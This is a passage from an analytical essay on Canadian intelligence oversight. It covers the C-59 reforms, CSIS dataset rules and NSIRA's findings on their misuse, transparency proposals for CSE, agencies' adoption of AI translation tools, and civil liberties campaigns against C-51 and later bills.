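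Parliament adopted the substance of this in section 22(3) of the CSE Act. According to BCCLA's summary, the section requires authorization for any activity that would intrude on what Canadians, or people in Canada, can reasonably expect to keep private.

Vonn had objected to Forcese's wording because CSE itself would decide, in secret, what people could reasonably expect to be private. Because there were so few authorizations, she thought it simpler to send every class of activity to the Commissioner, except CSE's assistance to other agencies. Parliament did not go that far. The Act does not say whether Canadians have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their metadata, as BCCLA points out, so Vonn's objection still applies to the most disputed kind of data.

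### Approving a class instead of a target

Forcese called the new system a "double lock", a term from Britain, where a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve the use of bulk powers. He was inclined to think it met the Supreme Court's standard, even though it lacks the detail of a warrant. If an agency is not targeting any Canadian, it cannot name one in an application. He thought the courts should relax the demand for detail in such cases but insist on independent approval in advance.

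The case for datasets is similar. West and Forcese imagine that an ally offers CSIS a list of people who crossed from Syria into Turkey, some of them perhaps Canadian. Until CSIS has the list, it cannot tell a judge how private or how useful the information is. Asking a judge to approve every later search of a name would overwhelm the court. C-59 therefore brings in the judge once CSIS knows what the list contains, but before it starts searching for names. The courts have yet to decide whether combining many harmless records into a revealing picture of someone counts as a search under the constitution, and this approach may settle that question in advance.

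An obvious objection to approving classes is that they are vague. A judge who grants a warrant decides whether a search of a particular person is justified, while the Intelligence Commissioner decides whether a minister was reasonable to approve a type of activity, and might find the decision reasonable while disagreeing with it. This matters more for CSE than for CSIS, because a Canadian dataset held by CSIS goes before a judge after the class has been approved, while CSE, once authorized, needs no further outside approval for particular acts of collection.

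The Commissioner sometimes refuses approval, as he did for a class of CSE activities in April 2024. The classes of Canadian datasets are less reassuring. When CSIS first asked the Federal Court for permission to keep a Canadian dataset, in 2021, the judge complained that "just about anything under the sun" could fall within the classes, which the minister and the Commissioner had both approved.

### The rules in use

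NSIRA reviewed how CSIS applied the dataset rules from January 2019 to June 2022, and followed some matters into 2023. One of its examples was that first Canadian dataset, which contained personal information from several government departments. A CSIS unit had looked up at least two of the names in the agency's operational database before anyone invoked the dataset rules. CSIS told the court that it had conducted no searches for intelligence purposes, while its staff gave NSIRA conflicting accounts of what had happened.

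CSIS also obtained emergency permission to search the names while it waited for the court. The analysts allowed for wide differences in spelling and date of birth, then kept partial matches because they could not rule them out. If a name was too common to exclude, they treated keeping it as strictly necessary. NSIRA rejected this reasoning and recommended that CSIS destroy the records. The director and the Commissioner had both approved the emergency search, so the double lock did not prevent the problem.

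The main problem with the foreign datasets was neglect. In October 2019 CSIS sent its director ten applications to keep data it already held. The Commissioner approved the first in December 2020, with recommendations about what such authorizations should contain, and by December 2022 had received and approved only two more. The law set no deadline for the director to decide, and CSIS kept the data in the meantime. As of April 2023 nobody had queried the first approved dataset, and in 2020 CSIS had not designated any employee who could lawfully do so. This is hard to reconcile with the view that CSIS urgently needed the power.

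In October 2022 NSIRA searched CSIS's corporate files and found tens of thousands of entries of Canadians' personal information from foreign datasets, which CSIS should have destroyed. Three years earlier CSIS had assured the minister of its "significant efforts" to comply.

A more basic problem was that CSIS had begun to avoid the dataset rules. At first it accepted that they applied to data without a direct and immediate link to a threat. By April 2022 it had decided to try section 12 first and use the dataset rules only for what section 12 did not cover. It gave NSIRA the example of a foreign list that might include some hostile actors. CSIS could collect the list under section 12, search it, keep any threat-related results and destroy the rest, all without asking the court or the Commissioner. NSIRA warned that this created a parallel system that weakened the strict test and lacked outside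 supervision.

Global News reported that CSIS called NSIRA's interpretation of "strictly necessary" "overly narrow" and said it would unreasonably impede the agency's work. CSIS had also told the minister that the dataset rules could not handle the volume and variety of data it needed. NSIRA put much of the blame on poor training, too few staff and unsuitable computer systems. CSIS agreed to send the uncensored review to the Federal Court. NSIRA confirmed in its *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024* that CSIS had since deleted certain datasets as recommended.

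These findings raise problems for both Forcese's and Vonn's positions. Forcese's safeguards work only if CSIS takes its data to the judge, and the complexity he admired gave CSIS a reason not to. Vonn wanted to rely on strict necessity, but CSIS stretched that test when no outsider had to approve its decision. A judge applying a loose standard may therefore protect people better than an agency applying a strict one to itself.

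The government revisited the dataset rules in 2024 with Bill C-70. According to openparliament.ca, a CSIS witness told MPs that a dataset mixing foreign and Canadian information had until then gone through two separate processes. Under the bill, the entire dataset would go to the Federal Court, as a Canadian dataset does. The witness said the existing safeguards would remain. The change strengthens protection for Canadians in mixed datasets, but only for data that CSIS handles under the dataset rules.

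### Data that anyone can find or buy

No court or commissioner has to approve CSIS's publicly available datasets, and C-59 did not define "publicly available". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) called this exception one of the most troubling parts of the scheme. The government apparently assumed that public information is not private. Forcese and West (2019) gave a counterexample in *Squaring the Constitutional Circle with CSIS Datasets*: the stolen customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Anyone could find the records online, but the customers had not given up their privacy.

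Forcese and West suggested excluding information from the public category if a Canadian still has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, so that it would go through the stricter Canadian process. Parliament declined to amend the CSIS Act this way. As a fallback, they wanted the minister to issue a direction on what counted as public. They also recognized that too broad an exclusion would force CSIS to seek court approval even for a phone book.

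CSIS promised Parliament that it would not treat hacked information as publicly available, and wrote the promise into its policies. NSIRA found that those policies still did not require staff to check public datasets for information that people could reasonably expect to be private. The omission was a particular risk with datasets from data brokers, who may have unlawfully obtained what they sell.

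In one case CSIS acquired a dataset under section 12, so the dataset rules did not apply. The dataset contained information about thousands of Canadians, some of it probably stolen. CSIS sought a senior official's approval in a memo that left out the warning about theft. The official was "not sold on the rationale" but agreed because the data "may indeed assist" an investigation, a reason much like the one the court had rejected in 2016. NSIRA found no reasonable grounds to suspect that the information related to a threat, and recommended that CSIS destroy it.

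The armed forces also buy data about people, but the CSIS dataset rules and the Intelligence Commissioner's powers do not cover the armed forces. In November 2026, The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026) reported on NSIRA's review of the military's online collection between February 2022 and February 2025. NSIRA accepted that the military had legal authority to collect public information from the internet for intelligence. But the military did not systematically record which approved operation each search was for, and its records did not adequately show that collecting information about Canadians was necessary.

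The Defence Department had criteria for evaluating companies that sell data but had not evaluated 15 providers that specialize in information about individuals. NSIRA warned that this might infringe the Charter right against unreasonable search. The department said it was reviewing the findings and considering how to strengthen its policies and oversight.

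## What the public can learn and contest

The public knows about the military's data purchases because NSIRA examined them and published its findings. In their draft for the 2017 Ottawa workshop, Parsons and Molnar argue that CSE should have to disclose far more about its work, because an agency can obey the law and still lack democratic legitimacy.

### Lawful but not legitimate

Parsons and Molnar think secrecy breaks the link between voters' consent and what CSE does. Voters are usually taken to consent to whatever an agency does within the law, because they elected the Parliament that passed it. Anyone can read the Act that governs CSE, but the public does not see how government lawyers interpret it or what CSE's staff do based on their advice. Parsons and Molnar's main example is CASCADE, the sensor project. Most people would take CSE's mandate to help protect important systems to mean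 guarding those systems, but CSE thought that doing this properly required watching traffic across the global internet.

The language of surveillance law, the subject of Christopher Prince's chapter, contributes to the problem. For example, officials give "directed at" and "intercepted" narrow meanings. More candid wording can help. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" incidentally acquire information about Canadians, but after criticism from the Intelligence Commissioner, it now says that it "will".

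A minister has to explain a department's conduct to Parliament, which can impose consequences for a bad answer. Parsons and Molnar call this vertical accountability. Horizontal accountability is owed to journalists, academics and campaign groups, who cannot compel an answer or punish anyone. They can embarrass a government, propose a remedy or advise a committee that lacks technical knowledge. To do any of this, they need information, the time and skill to digest it, and officials willing to listen.

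Vertical accountability also has weaknesses. The draft quotes the law professor Kent Roach, who warned that showing secrets to legislators who cannot reveal their concerns may simply let a government claim legitimacy for improper conduct. Ministers also depend on what the agency tells them. In May 2026, CFJC Today's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* (2026) reported NSIRA's finding that CSIS had not fully informed its minister of potentially illegal conduct by employees, including possible Charter violations. Bronskill's story also reports that the CSIS director's annual report did not adequately reflect the agency's legal problems.

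Parsons and Molnar also expect disclosure to restore trust in CSE, which is less certain because news of a failure could easily reduce trust. Their argument about consent is stronger because it holds even if people dislike what they learn.

### Four kinds of transparency

The draft proposes four kinds of disclosure. Three draw on the annual wiretap reports that Canadian governments already publish, and the fourth comes from the United States.

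| Kind | What the public would get | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Federal Court decisions with as little blacked out as possible | Wiretap reports, which explain the laws that authorize surveillance but not secret court rulings |
| Statistical | Yearly counts, including how often CSE assists police and CSIS | Wiretap reports, and US statistics on the NSA |
| Narrative | An account of what CSE did that year and why | Federal wiretap reports from before the mid-1990s, and the notes to the US statistics |
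| Proportionality | An outside body's judgment on whether the results justify the intrusion | The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |

The American statistics are quite detailed. They include an estimate of how many foreigners the NSA targets under Section 702, a law for collecting foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. They also show how many search terms officials used to look for a known American's messages in the collected communications, and how many intelligence reports contained an American's identity.

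Parsons and Molnar examined the federal and provincial wiretap reports in *Government Surveillance Accountability* and found the Canadian model much weaker. Since the 1970s, the law has required governments to report each year how many interceptions they requested and received, how they carried them out, and whether the results helped to secure convictions. Some governments did not table a report every year. The reports are hard to compare because governments used different formats, and governments explained little about what the numbers meant.

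Parsons and Molnar call these "secondary" gaps: a duty to report exists, but the government ignores it or meets it badly. In a "primary" gap, no such duty exists. Most of what they wanted to know about CSE fell into a primary gap, which a new law could fill. The wiretap reports suggest that the law would also have to prescribe the format and timetable for reporting. Otherwise, Parsons and Molnar warn, the reporting may provide only "a veneer of political legitimacy".

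Counts can also be misleading when technology changes. Parsons and Molnar cite earlier research that found a decline in federal wiretaps. The police may have been watching fewer people, or they may have switched to methods the reports do not cover.

The agencies defend secrecy by arguing that targets who learn how they collect information can evade collection, and that allies may stop sharing information if Canada reveals what they supplied. Parsons and Molnar reply that the United States publishes figures about the NSA without undue harm, and that nobody has shown that wiretap statistics damaged an investigation.

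This is a good answer on yearly totals, but not a conclusive one. If a target changed phones after reading a report, outsiders would probably never hear of it. CSE is also much smaller than the NSA, so one of its figures might reveal more about a particular operation. These concerns justify rounding a number or publishing it late, but not withholding every figure on incidental collection.

### What the latest reports disclose

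CSE now publishes far more numbers than it did when the contributors met in Ottawa. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* lists 4,178 staff, almost twice the 2016 figure. In the year to March 2026, CSE produced 3,976 foreign intelligence reports for 3,332 readers in 30 departments. The figures relevant to Canadians' privacy are harder to interpret.

| CSE's figure | What the number alone does not show |
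|---|---|
| 13 ministerial authorizations | How many people's communications each one affected |
| 55 requests for assistance | How many concerned Canadians |
| 930 disclosures of information identifying Canadians, from 1,107 requests | How many Canadians CSE identified |
| 186 compliance incidents involving Canadians' information | Whether an incident affected one person or thousands |

The third row concerns Canadians' identities, which CSE removes or masks before it shares a foreign intelligence report. Approved departments can then ask for the name. In 2025 CSE disclosed the information in 84 percent of cases. The rate could mean that departments ask only when they have a good reason or that CSE rarely refuses, but an outsider cannot tell which without examples.

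CSE's accountability statistics omit how many communications of Canadians it acquired incidentally and how many of those it kept, which are the most important figures. American officials publish comparable figures on searches for Americans, but the Canadian public is told only that CSE's incidental collection occurs.

Legal transparency has improved the most. In 2025 the Intelligence Commissioner issued 14 decisions and added 33 remarks on matters that concerned him but did not make an authorization unreasonable. His office publishes the decisions with secret passages removed, and its *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) explains the main ones. One decision concerned the CSIS Act, which allows certain employees to commit what would otherwise be crimes, but never to infringe a Charter right. Papers in the file raised the possibility that an infringement might be allowed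 if it could be justified as a reasonable limit on the right. The Commissioner told CSIS not to change its interpretation without making a full case for the change. In 2017 the public would probably not have heard about this issue.

Lux Ex Umbra credits the commissioners with steadily "widening the window" on CSE, "if ever so slowly", but the public still sees little of the agency. Wark judges in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* that the public will never see an actual authorization for a sensitive operation unless someone leaks it. The Commissioner himself has no right to see Cabinet documents, even when a minister relied on them. The Federal Court can also be slow to publish its rulings. In October 2024 it ruled on when CSIS may use communications between lawyers and clients, and CSE relied on that ruling in an application to the Commissioner. The court did not release the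 ruling until March 2025, so the Commissioner could not assess its effect until a later case.

CSE describes successes in some detail, such as an operation that disabled a ransomware group's systems and deleted data the group had stolen, but it gives only a total and a few general sentences about its 186 compliance incidents. CSE internally reviewed the information it had shared with foreign partners between 2020 and 2023 and found that staff had failed to follow its policies. The Commissioner then recommended that CSE adopt a policy on when to tell the public about compliance incidents.

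NSIRA publishes much of the missing narrative, but late. Its *2024 Annual Report*, tabled in December 2025, summarizes nine reviews. One, on how agencies circulated intelligence about China's political interference, led to NSIRA's first special report to Parliament. The details sometimes take longer to appear. In November 2024, NSIRA summarized its review of how CSE and CSIS work together, and meadowlakeNOW reports that it released the redacted text only later.

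Parsons and Molnar's criticism on proportionality is partly out of date. They objected that only the minister would have to weigh an activity against its effect on civil liberties, but the Commissioner now reviews the minister's reasoning on this point and publishes the result. However, he reviews one authorization at a time. Nobody has the job of telling the public whether a whole programme, such as the bulk collection of metadata, produces enough intelligence to justify its intrusion on Canadians. The American board did report on whole programmes, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of its members.

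### Watching the machines

Automated analysis makes these gaps more serious. CSE is developing a tool that uses large language models to translate data from more than 200 languages and extract relevant information. Analysts could query it in ordinary sentences, sort material by theme, and search by meaning as well as by keyword. CSIS planned to test AI tools in early 2026 for tasks including transcription and translation, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

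Automated translation lets an agency examine more foreign-language messages, a number until now limited by a shortage of linguists. When an analyst searches for a phone number, a reviewer can see exactly what the system looked for. If the system instead searches by meaning and returns messages that resemble a question, the reviewer may struggle to establish why it picked out one person and not another.

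CSE reports that it works within risk frameworks, keeps humans in charge, and has built test data to check how models behave before it uses them. It does not publish the test results. The Commissioner's 2025 report does not discuss AI.

In October 2025, NSIRA notified ministers that it was reviewing how security agencies use and govern AI (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, 2025). The review also covers how agencies define AI, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026). CSE has used machine learning for years, so a narrow definition could leave out older systems. The review was still in progress when NSIRA last updated its status.

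Two other projects may help. NSIRA has tried out a "technical assurance review" at CSE, in which it directly examines technical information and systems over a short period. In January 2026 it opened a review of CSE's targeting, which it announced in *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities* (2026).

### Campaigns since 2001

Information helps outsiders only if they can act on it. McSorley and Dagenais's organization, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), took part in the resistance their chapter covers. The group dates from 2002 and takes no government money.

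The case of Maher Arar shaped much of the early debate. American officials sent Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria in 2002, and he was tortured there. A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor found in 2006 that the RCMP had given the Americans inaccurate information about him. Campaigners could then show that careless information sharing had badly harmed a specific person. They have rarely been able to do the same for bulk collection, because the people it affects seldom find out.

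In February 2012 the Conservative government introduced Bill C-30, which would have let police obtain details about internet subscribers without a warrant. Strong public opposition, much of it online, led the government to drop the bill a year later.

In October 2014 attackers killed two soldiers, one in Ottawa and one in Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, Quebec. The government responded with Bill C-51, which made it easier for federal bodies to share information about people and allowed CSIS to disrupt threats as well as investigate them. Disruption could mean anything from warning a suspect's family to interfering with a bank transfer. If a measure would break the law or infringe a Charter right, CSIS needed a judge's warrant. Critics objected that the bill asked judges, who normally prevent Charter violations, to approve them in secret.

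The title of Monaghan and Steeves's chapter on the protests includes "connective action," political scientists' term for protest that spreads as individuals pass messages through their own online networks, without having to join an organization. Groups such as OpenMedia and Leadnow collected signatures online, and on 14 March 2015 people demonstrated in dozens of towns and cities.

The bill had exempted "lawful" protest from the information-sharing rules. Critics pointed out that a march without a permit might not qualify, and the government deleted the word "lawful". It also made explicit that CSIS officers had no police powers. The Conservative majority passed the bill with its main provisions intact.

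The protests' longer-term effect is harder to judge. The Liberals won the election that October after promising to amend the law, and in June 2019 the government told the House of Commons that C-59 kept its promise to correct "problematic elements" of C-51. But the Liberals had voted for C-51, and they had already said before the largest demonstrations that they would seek changes. The government also credited public inquiries, including O'Connor's, and reports by SIRC. The protests were not the only cause of the promise, but they probably made it harder to abandon.

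### What C-59 did to C-51

C-59 removed little of C-51 outright. It mostly kept the powers and narrowed them.

| Subject | Under C-51 | After C-59 |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | A federal body could disclose information that was relevant to the recipient's security work | Narrowed. The information must contribute to that work, and the disclosure must not affect privacy more than reasonably necessary |
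| Disruption by CSIS | A judge could approve measures that infringed the Charter | Kept, but a judge may approve only listed kinds of measure, and only if they comply with the Charter |
| Speech | Promoting "terrorism offences in general" was a crime | Replaced by a narrower crime of counselling someone to commit a terrorism offence |
| Preventive arrest | Police could act if arrest was "likely" to prevent terrorist activity | Narrowed. Arrest must be "necessary" |
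| No-fly list | The list received its own statute | Kept, with a way for travellers to avoid being mistaken for someone on it |

NSIRA now examines each year's disclosures under the information-sharing rules, and its *Review of federal institutions’ disclosures of information* covers those made in 2024.

CCLA thought C-59 made "notable improvements" but left serious problems from the 2015 law, C-51, in place and added provisions that might weaken Charter protections. C-51 had made it easier for agencies to share data, while C-59 set rules for CSIS's datasets and gave CSE the power to conduct offensive cyber operations. Campaigners who had demanded the repeal of C-51 ended up with a second law that explicitly allowed CSIS to hold data on people it did not suspect. C-59 was also much harder to mount a mass campaign against, because few people will march over legal tests such as whether a dataset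 should be "likely to assist" or "strictly necessary".

Opposition has revived over a "lawful access" bill that would make it easier for police and intelligence agencies to obtain digital information. The bill is numbered C-22, like the 2016 bill that created the parliamentarians' committee. In June 2026, 21 organizations and experts protested after the government cut off debate in committee, according to ICLMG's *Privacy experts and civil liberties groups denounce the Liberal government’s shut down* (2026). That November, The Canadian Press' *Liberals' 'lawful access' bill vulnerable to constitutional challenge* (2026) cited a law professor who said the bill's rules on retaining metadata could be unconstitutional.

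### The review that did not happen

Parliament expected that C-59 would need correction and wrote a mandatory review into the law. The review would have been an obvious chance for outsiders to present what they had learned since 2019. On 13 August 2026, Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law* reported that the deadline had passed without a review. By early December there was still no public sign that it had begun.

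The parliamentarians' committee has a similar problem. Its Act requires a review after five years, and in February 2026 the Conservative MP Dane Lloyd told a House of Commons committee that the review was several years overdue.

The delay has already disrupted oversight of CSIS. NSIRA cancelled a review of the agency because its own staff lacked proper legal protection, even though it had already found "issues of concern" (Nardi, 2025, *Intel watchdog cancelled CSIS review because of lack of legal protection*). NSIRA had expected the review of C-59 to deal with the reforms it needed.
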